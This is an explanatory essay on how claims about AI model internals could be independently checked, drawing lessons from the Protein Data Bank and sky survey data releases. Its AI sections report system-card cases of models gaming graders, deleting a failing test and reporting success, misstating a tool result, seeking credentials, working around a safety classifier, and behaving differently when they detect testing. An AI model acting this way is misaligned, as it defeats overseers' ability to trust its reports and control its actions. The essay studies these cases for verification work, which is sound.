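# Open research artifacts and the independent verification of claims about AI model internals

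## What a claim about a model's internals is, and what can be released to check it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by doing arithmetic on a very large set of learned numbers. Most of what people know about such a model comes from testers giving it questions or tasks and reading its outputs. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes between receiving a prompt and producing a reply, and AI companies now cite their findings when they argue that a model is safe to release. An *internals claim* is a statement about what a model represents or computes internally.

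Anyone with access to a model can test a claim about its outputs by asking it the same questions. A claim about its internals is harder to test because the evidence is in files that usually only the developer has. Outsiders therefore depend on what the developer releases, which might be the model itself, recordings of its internal numbers, or the tools that turn those numbers into words. Often the developer releases only a written account in the *system card*, the report on its tests that it publishes with a new model.

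### Claims from the 2026 system cards

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made several claims about model internals in its 2026 system cards. One concerns *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test could pass its tests and still be dangerous, so Anthropic tried to weaken this recognition by altering the model's internal state. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the method. Researchers gave the model pairs of prompts, for example one about an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and one about an AI simply having a conversation. They recorded the model's internal numbers for both and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction that represents "test rather than ordinary conversation". They then shifted the model's internal numbers in the opposite direction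 while an automated auditor ran it through staged scenarios and scored its behavior.

They tried four such directions and random controls built from harmless pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Pushing against the testing-versus-conversation direction made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more, mostly by cooperating with harmful users and harmful standing instructions. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero.

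Anthropic offers two readings of this. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to assist misuse in real use than the tests suggest, or noticing that a request looks staged may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be wary outside tests too. Readers can follow this reasoning and query Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public, but they cannot redo the experiment. A chat window does not let them record or alter the model's internal numbers, and Anthropic does not publish the files they would need to do so.

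In April, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release largely because of its skill at hacking. Its researchers used internal evidence to search transcripts from training. They listed worrying concepts, including deception, distress and reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task), and found components of the model's internal numbers that seemed to match each one. They flagged a sampled transcript if a component's highest level in it fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude-based software grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. Staff reviewed the most concerning clusters by hand.

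In one flagged episode, the model searched the file system for the criteria for scoring its task while a component labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files and emptied them instead, while a component labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. For each component it presents, Anthropic prints the label, some passages that strongly activate the component, and the output words it promotes. Readers can judge whether the label fits these samples, but they cannot see the passages Anthropic did not print, and most have no access to the model.

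By June, a claim of this sort had moved into the summary at the front of a system card. Discussing Claude Mythos 5's occasional reckless actions, Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". The word "aware" here summarizes results from a complex set of methods.

### From weights to steering

A model's *weights* are the learned numbers that define it. Anyone who has them can run, inspect and modify the model. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model uses its weights to turn the numbers for a token into new numbers. An *activation* is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. Activations change with the text but the weights don't, so anyone with the weights can produce activations for any text. Someone who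 has only recorded activations can check claims only against the texts that were used to produce them.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Suppose one contained three:

x = (3.2, 5.0, 2.0)

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read one property from activations. Researchers collect activations from texts with the property and texts without it, then fit a rule that separates the two groups. Suppose the rule for "this is a test" multiplies the three numbers by 1, −1 and 2, adds the results, and reports a test when the total exceeds 1.5. Here the total is 3.2 − 5.0 + 4.0 = 2.2, so the probe reports a test.

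A probe covers only the property its makers chose. A *dictionary* has a wider reach. It is a trained tool, usually of a type called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Its training favours sums that come close to the original activation and use few directions. Each direction is a *feature*. If two features are active on this token, with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), the sum might be:

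(3.2, 5.0, 2.0) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) + (0.2, −0.2, 0.4)

The 5 and the 2 are the strengths of the features on this token. The last term is the error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to capture. Its squared length is 0.24, about 0.6 percent of the whole activation's 39.24. Researchers summarise such errors over many activations as the *fraction of variance explained*, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. This dictionary is excellent by that standard, but even a small error can contain the information a researcher is looking for. When the probe is applied to each term separately, the first feature contributes −1.0 to the total, the second 2.0, and the error 1.2. Without the error, the total falls from 2.2 to 1.0, which is below the threshold, so the probe no longer indicates a test.

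This arithmetic doesn't show what the second feature means. To write a *feature label*, a person or another model looks at the passages where the feature is strongest and the output words it promotes, and summarizes them in a short phrase. The March revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes an early version of the model replying in Russian to an English message from someone drinking vodka. A feature that promoted words such as "Russia" and "Moscow" became active at the sixth word of the message, before any mention of vodka. Few people would dispute the label "Russia" for this feature, but most labels that bear on safety are less obvious.

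*Steering* means adding or removing a direction in the activations to see whether behaviour changes. Removing the second feature entirely from the example activation leaves (3.2, 3.8, 0.4), which the model uses to compute its remaining layers. In the evaluation-awareness experiment, Anthropic steered at every layer, with a strength equal to a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer. At much higher strengths, the model's output began to degenerate. A tenth of the toy activation's length is about 0.63, enough to reduce the second feature from 2 to roughly 1.4. So when the card describes "inhibiting" a representation, it means weakening it, and Anthropic's own follow-up supports this reading. On the blackmail test, steering nearly eliminated the model's explicit remarks about being tested. A separate tool that describes activations in English found unspoken signs of evaluation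 awareness substantially less often than before, but still at a fairly high rate.

### Four kinds of claim

Internals claims run from modest to very ambitious, and a single sentence in a system card can contain several at once.

The most modest claim is that a feature exists, meaning that some direction in the activations responds consistently to a recognisable set of texts. Examples are enough to make this plausible if some of them are texts that were not used to train the dictionary. It also helps to know that the dictionary fits the model under study. Anthropic trained its Opus 4.6 dictionary on a single snapshot from the later phase of training, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It then confirmed that the error and the number of active features stayed stable on other snapshots. This is a sensible check on the dictionary as a whole, but it does not support any particular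 label.

Showing that a feature's label is right requires a serious search for counterexamples that finds none. Counterexamples are texts outside the label that activate the feature, and texts the label covers that do not. In a case from the Mythos Preview card, a safety classifier had stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model planned a workaround, and features for policy violation and secrecy became active as it wrote. Yet the English descriptions of its activations presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model getting round a check, and did not show that it regarded doing so as wrong. A label like "policy violation" can blur that distinction, and the claim that a model is "aware" of transgressing requires evidence that it regarded its action as wrong.

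A feature can be active during a behaviour without causing it, so a causal claim needs further evidence. Opus 4.6 once received the answer 492 from a software tool and told the user that the tool had returned 491, which was the correct answer. Anthropic traced which internal components had fed into the model's answer and found that the model had already worked out 491 while processing the question, before it called the tool, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's. Features for deception and error became active on the tokens after the false report, too late to have produced it, so their activity does not show that deliberate deceit was the cause.

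Steering gives better evidence about causes, though it is easy to misread. In one Mythos Preview transcript, the model searched for login credentials it should not have had, and Anthropic steered it with a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". Turning the feature down reduced the searching because the model proceeded with the task by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the searching, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Testing only one of these settings would have given a misleading picture of what the feature does.

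A definition can also imply a causal claim. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that 43 percent of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, against 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. A judge model assigns the score after an investigator with interpretability tools has reviewed the transcript, and a 6 is supposed to mean that internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model makes. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. The objection is fair, because if the awareness shapes choices in 43 percent of transcripts, readers need to know whether it makes them better or worse.

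The claim that something dangerous is absent from a model is the most reassuring kind and the hardest to support. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined the features whose activity had changed most during the later stages of training and reported no particularly concerning patterns. This result deserves some weight because the same procedure had revealed a sharp rise in evaluation awareness in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it can evidently detect at least one kind of problem. How much weight it deserves depends on how likely the procedure was to find a dangerous feature if one were present.

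Two interpretability tools gave Anthropic different results on Mythos Preview. The model was told to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. It broke another test, deleted the file containing it, and reported success. A tool that describes activations in English produced descriptions referring to a grader on roughly a tenth of the tokens, although the model never mentioned grading. The dictionary of learned features showed no feature for it. Anthropic was inclined to believe the descriptions and suspected that the dictionary was too small to have learned the relevant feature. If Anthropic had used only the dictionary, it would have accurately reported finding no such feature.

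The burden of proof for a claim about a model's internals grows roughly in this order: showing that something exists requires examples, showing that a label is right requires a search for counterexamples that finds none, showing that something is a cause requires interventions, and showing that something is absent requires some measure of what the inspection misses.

### Recomputation, reanalysis and replication

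When people say a result "replicates," they can mean several different things. *Recomputation* is running the original analysis again on the original material. It catches copying errors, missing settings, results from the wrong version of a model, and code that doesn't match its description. Anthropic made a similarly small correction to Opus 4.6's card within days of publication, changing one benchmark score from 70.7 to 70.6 percent. Recomputation cannot catch a bad design. If the calibration set behind the 99th-percentile rule was unrepresentative, rerunning the same code on it will flag the same transcripts.

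*Reanalysis* applies a different analysis to the original material. The changelog of the same card has an example from outside interpretability. In March 2026 Anthropic ran an improved cheating detector on a web-search benchmark that Opus 4.6 had already taken. The new detector found three unintended solutions that the old one had missed, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent even though the model's answers had not changed. A reanalysis of internals evidence might use a second dictionary, a different flagging threshold, or a labeller who has not seen the company's labels.

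Such changes can matter a lot. In its Mythos Preview audits, Anthropic found that a probe for evaluation awareness correlated only weakly with the English descriptions of activations. The company used the descriptions and what the model wrote to class 7.6 percent of the model's turns as showing evaluation awareness, and the probe might well have given a different figure. Reanalysis reveals this dependence on the analyst's choices, but if the transcripts are unusual, every analysis of them will have the same problem.

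*Replication* tests the same claim on new material, such as another model or dataset. Anthropic did this in-house when it repeated the evaluation-awareness experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, using three newly built directions instead of the four it had used on Opus 4.6. The main finding held up, with steering again leading to moderately more misbehaviour, above all cooperation with misuse. However, all three directions made much of a difference in Mythos Preview, while only one had in Opus 4.6. Replication is the best protection against flukes, but a failed replication is hard to interpret because the original result may have been wrong or the new model may simply be different. An outsider who repeated the experiment on an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, would learn something about the method but little about Claude.

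These checks require different releases. Recomputation requires the original prompts and transcripts, the code and its settings, the dictionary if the analysis used one, and either the weights or the recorded activations. Many reanalyses can start from the activations alone. Replication can start from a sufficiently exact description, and is faster when someone has already published good tools for an open model, as Google DeepMind did with the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries.

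The developer has to release artifacts from the same version of the model that it analyzed. Anthropic ran the white-box analyses in the Mythos Preview card on a variety of early versions. By September it had adopted natural language autoencoders, pairs of models that turn an activation into English text and rebuild the activation from that text, but every activation in the internals analysis of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still came from an early snapshot. Outsiders could not recompute those results from the finished model's weights alone.

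### What makes a check independent

A check can be technically sound and still add little if the people who made the claim also controlled the check. It matters who picked the data, who wrote the code, and who decided what to ask.

An outsider who receives Anthropic's code and the transcripts Anthropic selected can verify the arithmetic. An outsider who writes new code for the same transcripts can also find mistakes in the original program, including ones that would recur every time it was run. Finding out whether a "strategic manipulation" feature also responds to chess commentary or a negotiation textbook requires new texts, and someone with no stake in the label is best placed to choose texts that might show the label is wrong.

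Models now do much of the reading. In the September work, a Claude-based investigator examined the transcripts and Claude grouped the findings before humans reviewed them. A developer's model is not neutral when it assesses a closely related model. In a separate test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad conduct 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that the author was another instance of Claude. That difference is too small to change many conclusions, but an outside checker could avoid this source of bias by using another company's model.

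Access to a model does not by itself amount to a check either. Before the release of Opus 4.6, the testing organisation Apollo Research received early versions on 24 and 26 January. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. It expected those experiments to take a long time and gave no formal assessment. In a summary that Anthropic published, Apollo said its tests should not be treated as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

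Control over the question is the easiest of the three to overlook. cheema wanted to know how much evaluation awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, which the card had largely left open, but could only write a blog post about it. To answer the question, an outsider would have to steer the model and compare its behavior, which requires the weights or the cooperation of someone who has them.

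## How the Protein Data Bank made molecular structures checkable

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, used to rely on one another's written accounts in much the same way. A laboratory would publish a picture of a protein and explain how it had worked out the structure, but often didn't release the measurements. Now nearly every new protein structure from X-ray work comes with a public file of those measurements, and anyone with the right software can test the structure against them. This change took decades, during which leading journals published several wrong or invented structures.

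The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is a free public archive of molecular structures. It opened in 1971 with seven structures and reached 100,000 in 2014 (Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues, 2014, *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource*). The Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB), a consortium of data centres in the United States, Europe and Japan, runs the archive.

### How researchers fit a structure to measurements

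Most of the archive's structures come from X-ray crystallography, which accounted for 89 percent of them in March 2017 (Gore, Sanz García and colleagues, *Validation of Structures in the Protein Data Bank*, 2017). Researchers grow a crystal that contains a huge number of copies of the molecule, fire X-rays at it, and record the pattern of spots that the scattered X-rays make on a detector. Each spot is a *reflection*, and its brightness gives a structure factor amplitude. Each reflection also has a phase, which is the position of its wave crests relative to the others. The detector can't record phases, so researchers have to recover them indirectly. They use the amplitudes and phases to calculate a map of where the electrons in the crystal are, then build a model into the map, which is a list of coordinates for the atoms. In the last step, called *refinement*, a computer adjusts the model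 until it predicts the measured amplitudes as closely as it can.

So a published structure is an interpretation of data, and it can fit the data well or badly. The *R factor* measures how badly:

R = sum of |observed amplitude − predicted amplitude| ÷ sum of observed amplitudes

Suppose three reflections have observed amplitudes of 100, 60 and 40, and the model predicts 90, 66 and 44. The differences are 10, 6 and 4, which add up to 20. The observed amplitudes add up to 200, so R is 20/200, or 10 percent. A perfect model would score 0 percent and a random arrangement of atoms about 60 percent.

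Refinement adjusts a model to lower R, and a model with enough adjustable numbers can lower it by fitting noise. In 1992 the crystallographer Axel Brünger proposed setting aside a small share of the reflections, usually 5 to 10 percent, before refinement begins. The *free R factor* is the same ratio calculated on those reflections alone. Since the computer never adjusts the model to fit them, a free R far above R suggests that the model has fitted noise. A good value depends on the resolution, the size of the finest detail in the data, measured in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) cites a rule of thumb that free R should not exceed 25 percent at 2 Å. Less detailed data give higher values.

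Free R summarizes a whole model in one number, as the fraction of variance explained does for a dictionary, so a good overall value can hide a bad region. Dauter, Wlodawer and colleagues (2014), in *Avoidable errors in deposited macromolecular structures*, argue that a checker needs to judge both how well any part of a model fits the evidence and how plausible it is given what chemists already know about bond lengths, angles and so on. A checker can judge plausibility from the coordinates alone, but also needs the measurements to judge fit.

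### From coordinates to validation reports

For its first decades the archive collected mainly coordinates. In the 1980s hundreds of scientists signed a petition for compulsory deposit organised by Fred Richards of Yale, and in 1989 the International Union of Crystallography published guidelines. Journals then began to require deposit for publication, and in the early 1990s the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, a US government funder, required it of its grantees. These early rules covered only the coordinates, according to Berman and colleagues.

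Some researchers voluntarily deposited their measurements. Gore and colleagues cite an older finding that crystallographers were less likely to do so when their models had a high free R. Data were therefore missing disproportionately for the models that most needed checking. This is a strong argument against leaving release to researchers' discretion, even if nobody was consciously hiding anything.

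According to its deposition policies (2025), wwPDB has required depositors to submit structure factors since 1 February 2008. In *Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review*, Joosten, Soueidan and colleagues (2013) found both the model and the data for 99.8 percent of the crystal structures submitted between 2011 and 2013.

Few readers have the time or training to download the data and test a structure themselves, so in April 2008 wwPDB convened a task force to decide what the archive should test for them. Its report, *A New Generation of Crystallographic Validation Tools for the Protein Data Bank* (Read, Adams and colleagues, 2011), proposed a short summary of each structure that journal editors and referees could read before publication. wwPDB has produced these validation reports for new X-ray structures since 2013 and later added them for older entries.

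A report covers the model, the measurements and the fit between them. For the model, it counts oddities such as *Ramachandran outliers*, places where the protein's backbone bends at angles almost never seen in well-determined proteins. For the fit, wwPDB's software recalculates R and free R from the deposited files for every new crystal structure and prints them next to the depositor's figures. The first page ranks the structure against the whole archive and against structures of similar resolution. Gore and colleagues explain that wwPDB chose measures for this page that refinement programs don't usually optimise directly, which makes a good rank harder to get by tuning. A flagged oddity can still be real. For example, one amino acid in the protein annexin always appears as an outlier because it helps to hold a calcium ion.

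By 2017 the Nature Publishing Group, *eLife* and several other publishers and journals required authors to submit the report with their manuscripts. But referees can use the report only if it is ready when they review the paper. Among structures from 2012 whose dates they could trace, Joosten and colleagues found that authors had deposited about a third only after sending the paper to a journal. This was most common at some of the most prestigious journals. Between 2000 and 2012, authors deposited structures after submission for 69 percent of the *Nature* papers in the sample, compared with 5 percent at *Proteins*, whose instructions clearly told authors to deposit at submission. The wwPDB's rules also prevent referees from getting unreleased data from the archive, so unless authors supply the files, outsiders can begin checking them only after publication.

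### A sign error in five papers

MsbA and EmrE are transporters, proteins that move other molecules across a cell membrane. Between 2001 and 2005 a group led by Geoffrey Chang published five papers on their structures, three of them in *Science*. All five structures were wrong, and the group retracted the papers in 2006 and 2007. *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) reconstructed how this happened.

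To recover the phases, the group had soaked heavy atoms such as mercury or osmium into the crystals. Heavy atoms create slight differences in brightness between pairs of reflections that would otherwise match, and crystallographers use the size and sign of these differences to work out the phases. The group converted its data with an in-house program whose source code was unavailable. The program swapped the two members of each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference and made the electron map a mirror image of the true one. Proteins have a handedness, so the group was fitting its protein model to a map with the wrong handedness.

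To test whether the usual statistics would have revealed the error, Jeffrey reversed the signs in two sets of sound data and ran standard software on them. The statistics would not have revealed it. For a protein measured at 1.8 Å, the software's main indicator of success was 73.5 percent with the correct signs and 73.6 percent with reversed ones. A crystallographer looking at the map at that resolution would still have noticed helices coiling the wrong way. In the other data set, the coiling was clear at 3.8 Å but very hard to see when Jeffrey redrew the map at 4.5 Å, the resolution of the first MsbA paper.

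The first MsbA model's free R was a warning sign. It was 45 percent, at the very top of the range for structures of similar resolution, which averaged 33 percent. The group attributed the poor fit to disorder in the crystal and replaced the single model with 16 copies that could shift separately. This is a legitimate way to represent a molecule that moves, but it also multiplies the number of adjustable parameters by 16, at a resolution where there were already too few measurements. The table gives Jeffrey's figures for this model and some of the others.

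| Model | Resolution (Å) | R (%) | Free R (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsbA from *E. coli*, wrong, single copy | 4.5 | 38 | 45 | 7 |
| MsbA from *E. coli*, wrong, 16 copies | 4.5 | 27 | 38 | 11 |
| MsbA from *E. coli*, corrected | 5.3 | 28 | 31 | 3 |
| MsbA from *Salmonella*, wrong, multiple copies | 4.2 | 28 | 33 | 5 |
| MsbA from *Salmonella*, corrected | 4.2 | 34 | 36 | 2 |
| EmrE with a bound molecule, wrong, multiple copies | 3.7 | 28 | 35 | 7 |
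| EmrE with a bound molecule, corrected | 4.0 | 33 | 36 | 3 |

The extra copies lowered free R by 7 points but widened the gap between R and free R, which is a sign of overfitting. For the *Salmonella* protein and for EmrE, the wrong model has a better free R than the corrected one, so a reader comparing only free R would have preferred the wrong structures.

Two other choices made the R factors look better than they should have. The crystals contained several near-identical copies of the protein, so many reflections were related to one another. Because the group picked its test reflections at random, the set used for refinement contained information about the test set. For most of the structures, the group also discarded the weakest reflections. Jeffrey compared figures for the corrected MsbA structures with and without this step and found that it could lower the R factors by up to 4 points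 while removing up to 32 percent of the reflections. He calls the original error a simple mistake and thinks it persisted because the group seems to have cared more about a publishable free R than about how well the model matched the map.

Other researchers' experiments exposed the error. In 2006 Dawson and Locher published the structure of a related transporter, which was incompatible with the MsbA models. According to Korkhov and Tate (2009) in *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE*, both EmrE crystal structures were completely different from one that another team had obtained by electron microscopy in 2003, before either crystal paper appeared.

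Replication caught this error, and recomputation might well have missed it. The reversed data and the mirror-image map agree with each other, so anyone who repeated the phase calculation from the converted files would have got the same map. A careful comparison of the model with the map could have revealed a problem, but for some of these structures the group had deposited only the alpha carbons, one atom per amino acid, so outsiders could not examine the rest. The group again deposited only alpha carbons for corrected versions. It had made the mistake before the phase calculation, when it converted the measurements. A developer that releases recorded activations but not the code that recorded them could likewise leave outsiders unable to check for errors in the recording.

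### Invented structures

Also in 2006, *Nature* published three models of the human immune protein C3b and its relatives back to back, each from a different laboratory. Kleywegt, Adams and colleagues (2024) describe in *Community recommendations on cryoEM data archiving and validation* how researchers compared the models and found that one differed from the others and had physically unlikely features. Researchers came to suspect about a dozen structures by the scientist responsible, H. M. Krishna Murthy of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, and the US Office of Research Integrity eventually confirmed that he had falsified or fabricated them. The comparison was possible because other laboratories had studied the same protein at the same time, which is not the case for most structures.

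Kleywegt and colleagues say the case led directly to the 2008 rule on structure factors, while Berman and colleagues describe the rule as the result of long discussion in the field. Both accounts can be true, since the scandal could have settled a debate that had been going on for years.

The task force ran its tests of models and data across the archive, and Berman and colleagues report that the tests picked out the suspected fabrications. Read and colleagues write that their criteria would have flagged the best-known wrong structures. These results are encouraging, but the testers already knew which structures were suspect, so the results don't show how many others the tests would miss.

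Removing the structures took much longer than identifying them as suspect. *Conclusion of ORI Misconduct Review Results in Obsoletion of PDB Structures*, a notice from RCSB PDB, the consortium's American member, gives the chronology. In December 2009 the university announced that it planned to retract 12 of Murthy's archive entries and 10 papers. Journals retracted four of the papers, and wwPDB marked the five matching entries as obsolete. The other seven kept their normal status until the Office of Research Integrity made a formal request on 23 April 2018, more than eight years after the announcement.

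wwPDB's current rules explain the wait. When a third party such as an employer asks for an entry's removal on grounds of misconduct, wwPDB acts only if a journal has retracted the main paper or a government agency has published a formal report. The rule protects researchers from unproven accusations. Its price in this case was that for eight years anyone could download structures that the author's own university had disowned, with no change in their status to warn them.

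Chemists keep the structures of smaller molecules in a separate archive, the Cambridge Structural Database. Small-molecule crystallography also had a fraud scandal, in which the data files played a larger part. *The four Rs and crystal structure analysis* (Helliwell and Massera, 2022) describes fabricated structures that appeared in the journal *Acta Crystallographica Section E* between about 2004 and 2011. The forgers took genuine measurements of a correctly determined compound and presented them as measurements of a new one. They changed the model to match, replacing zinc with copper, cobalt or nickel, or a carbon group with a nitrogen group or an oxygen atom. Elements next to each other in the periodic table scatter X-rays similarly, so the altered model could still fit the measurements tolerably well.

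Two different compounds do not produce the same measurements down to the noise, so matching data could expose forged papers that might each look like an ordinary report of a new compound. Helliwell and Massera credit the discovery to the journal's requirement that authors submit their data.

The deposit requirement helped people find the fraud but did not prevent it, even though an automated checking program, checkCIF, had been available since 1998, six years before the first of these papers. Fabrication has also continued despite compulsory deposit. Helliwell and Massera mention an allegation, made in a preliminary report, that a paper mill, a business that produces fake research, produced nearly 800 papers about invented porous materials with supposed medical uses. Many of the structures are in the Cambridge database, whose staff were investigating them in 2022.

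### Re-refining the archive

Public data also let people improve structures that are broadly right. The PDB-REDO project automatically runs current refinement software on the archive's crystal structures and publishes the new versions alongside the originals. This requires the experimental data as well as the coordinates.

A reanalysis can change a conclusion that matters outside crystallography. Dauter and colleagues give the example of a lipoxygenase, an enzyme whose structure with a bound inhibitor appeared in 1997. In 2008 other researchers reinterpreted the original measurements under a different assumption about the crystal's symmetry, which significantly changed the shape and size of the enzyme's binding pocket. Molecules that chemists had proposed as binders no longer fitted. Dauter and colleagues write that without the original data, drug researchers could not have told which version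 was right.

Automated correction has limits. Dauter and colleagues examined a structure of the enzyme proteinase K with excellent data, at 1.0 Å, and found more than 20 side chains (the parts of a protein that branch off its backbone) outside the clear electron density. PDB-REDO improved some of them, but refinement software makes small adjustments and can't correct an atom that starts too far from its proper place. It also left a wrong amino acid at one position. A person corrected these faults by hand. The same type of error appeared in 20 entries from the same researchers, who had apparently refined them without looking at the maps. In another entry, the density for six missing amino acids was plain, but the depositors had placed scattered water molecules in it, and PDB-REDO did not fix the mistake.

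Some surviving errors are record-keeping slips. Dauter and colleagues found 89 structures with a free R lower than R, the reverse of the expected order, and in at least one case the depositor had probably swapped the two numbers. Another entry lists an R factor of 61.5 percent, worse than a random set of atoms would give. Slips like these spoil statistical studies of the archive, even when the structures themselves are correct.

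Protein models have improved overall. Gore and colleagues found that the share of Ramachandran outliers in crystal structures stayed roughly constant until about 2005 and then began to fall. In 2016, only 25 new crystal structures, or 0.2 percent, had more than 5 percent outliers. The improvement began before the 2008 rule and well before the first validation reports in 2013, so the reports can't explain all of it. Better software and growing attention to validation probably explain much of it, and compulsory data deposition may have contributed.

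Ligands, the small molecules bound to proteins, are often the part of a structure that drug designers care about most, but their geometry did not improve over the same decade. Structures from nuclear magnetic resonance, a different technique, showed no clear improvement either. Gore and colleagues note that the archive had too few examples of most ligands to set reliable norms for their fit to the map. Checks seem to have worked best where there were many good examples for comparison.

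The economists Hill and Stein suspected that competition to publish first makes scientists rush and produce worse structures, and they used the archive to investigate. They took 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein, and used facts known in advance to predict how often other papers would cite each one. Projects at the 90th percentile of this "potential" were 4 percentage points more likely than projects at the 10th to end in a race between two teams, an increase of 60 percent. Scientists also finished the high-potential projects more than two months faster, and the resulting structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on a quality index of resolution, free R and Ramachandran outliers.

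There is a good case that racing is at least part of the cause of the lower quality, though important proteins may also be harder to solve. Controlling for the size of the molecule made little difference to the result. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to cover many kinds of protein and who publish papers on only about 20 percent of their structures. If difficulty were the cause, quality should fall with potential just as steeply for these groups, but it fell less. In a survey experiment, researchers said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks on a project they believed to be competitive.

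Later deposits of the same proteins recovered most of the lost quality, but usually through a new experiment. Hill and Stein assume a price of about $120,000 per structure and estimate the cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion if they allow for more uncertainty in that price. Lower quality in this study mostly means a blurrier or less careful model, a much milder fault than MsbA's. The most sought-after results were on average the least carefully made. Compulsory deposit did not remove the incentive to hurry, but it gave Hill and Stein the dates and scores they needed to measure the effect.

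### Who may correct an entry

An outsider who finds an error can publish the finding and write to the depositors, but cannot change their entry, because wwPDB's rules give the head of their research group the final say over it. Outsiders may deposit their own re-refined version of someone else's data as a separate entry, which must cite the original, and wwPDB will not release it until a peer-reviewed paper describes it. This keeps casual or hostile revisions out of the archive, but it also means that an error too minor for a paper of its own stays until the original depositors choose to fix it.

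Until 2019, depositors who replaced their own coordinates got a new identifier, while older papers still cited the old one. That July, as wwPDB's *2019 News* (2019) announced, the archive introduced versions, which let depositors submit better coordinates under the same identifier. At first it allowed one replacement per entry per year and three per lead researcher, and only for structures deposited through the system it introduced in 2014. wwPDB keeps every major version and records what changed. If the measurements change, depositors must create a new entry, which can then replace the old one.

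No one can withdraw a structure after its release. An obsolete entry stays in the public files, and a search for it on the main website leads to its replacement if there is one. If there is none, because the structure was fraudulent or wrong, the entry must include the reason it was made obsolete. wwPDB also stores a dated copy of the whole archive for every year since 2005, so readers of an old paper can find the files as they were when it was written.

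## How public survey data exposed errors, and what happened where data were closed

The mistake behind the MsbA structures happened in a data-conversion step that outsiders could not examine. Astronomers running large sky surveys publish several stages of their processing, from detector images to finished catalogues, so outsiders can look for errors at more than one point. In 2014, critics of a famous cosmology result lacked the data they needed and had to work from a conference slide.

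### What a sky survey releases

The Sloan Digital Sky Survey takes images of the sky through five colour filters and records spectra, which show how much of an object's light falls at each wavelength. *The Second Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* describes images of 3,324 square degrees of sky, a catalogue of over 88 million objects, and 367,360 spectra. To make the catalogue, software finds each object in the images, subtracts the background glow of the sky, fits a simple shape to what remains, and records a position and a brightness. Calibration puts these measurements on one scale, so that a star has the same recorded brightness whether it was photographed on a hazy night or a clear one. Brightnesses in that release were good to about 2 percent.

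Anyone who doubts a catalogue entry can check it against the image. Some releases also include the software needed to redo the processing. *Sloan Digital Sky Survey Imaging of Low Galactic Latitude Fields*, for example, lists software alongside the calibrated images and the catalogues. An AI developer that publishes only feature labels and a few sample passages is releasing something like a page of the catalogue without the images or software needed to check it.

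Sloan's scientists also publish the flaws they know about. For the second release, they corrected an error in the shape-fitting software, reran it on all the data from the two earlier releases, and reissued those data. *The Fourth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* described a newly discovered error in how the software estimated the sky background near bright galaxies, which distorted the counts of faint galaxies around them. *The Sixth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2007) reported measurements of another fault in the sky subtraction, which made large galaxies look too faint. For some of the brightest, the error exceeded 0.2 magnitudes, or about 17 percent of their light.

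Everyone who uses Sloan works from the same calibrated files, so an error that one person finds and its correction both bear on everyone's results. If astronomers with private calibrations got different results, they would first have to work out whether they disagreed about the sky or about their instruments. Sloan still publishes its data this way. *The Twentieth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2026) covers more than 3 million spectra and includes eighteen additional catalogues that build on them.

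### Gaia's parallax offset

The European Space Agency's Gaia satellite measured the distances to more than a billion stars by *parallax*, the small shift in a star's apparent position as the satellite orbits the Sun. A star's distance in parsecs (3.26 light-years each) is 1 divided by its parallax in arcseconds (1/3600 of a degree each).

The parallaxes in Gaia's second data release, in April 2018, were on average slightly too small, and Gaia's team said so at the time. The team had looked at half a million quasars, which are so far away that their true parallax is practically zero, and found a median parallax of −29 microarcseconds (millionths of an arcsecond). According to *Benfords law in the Gaia universe* (2020), the team had investigated the offset with about 30 methods and samples before the release, and had seen hints that it varied with a star's position, brightness and colour.

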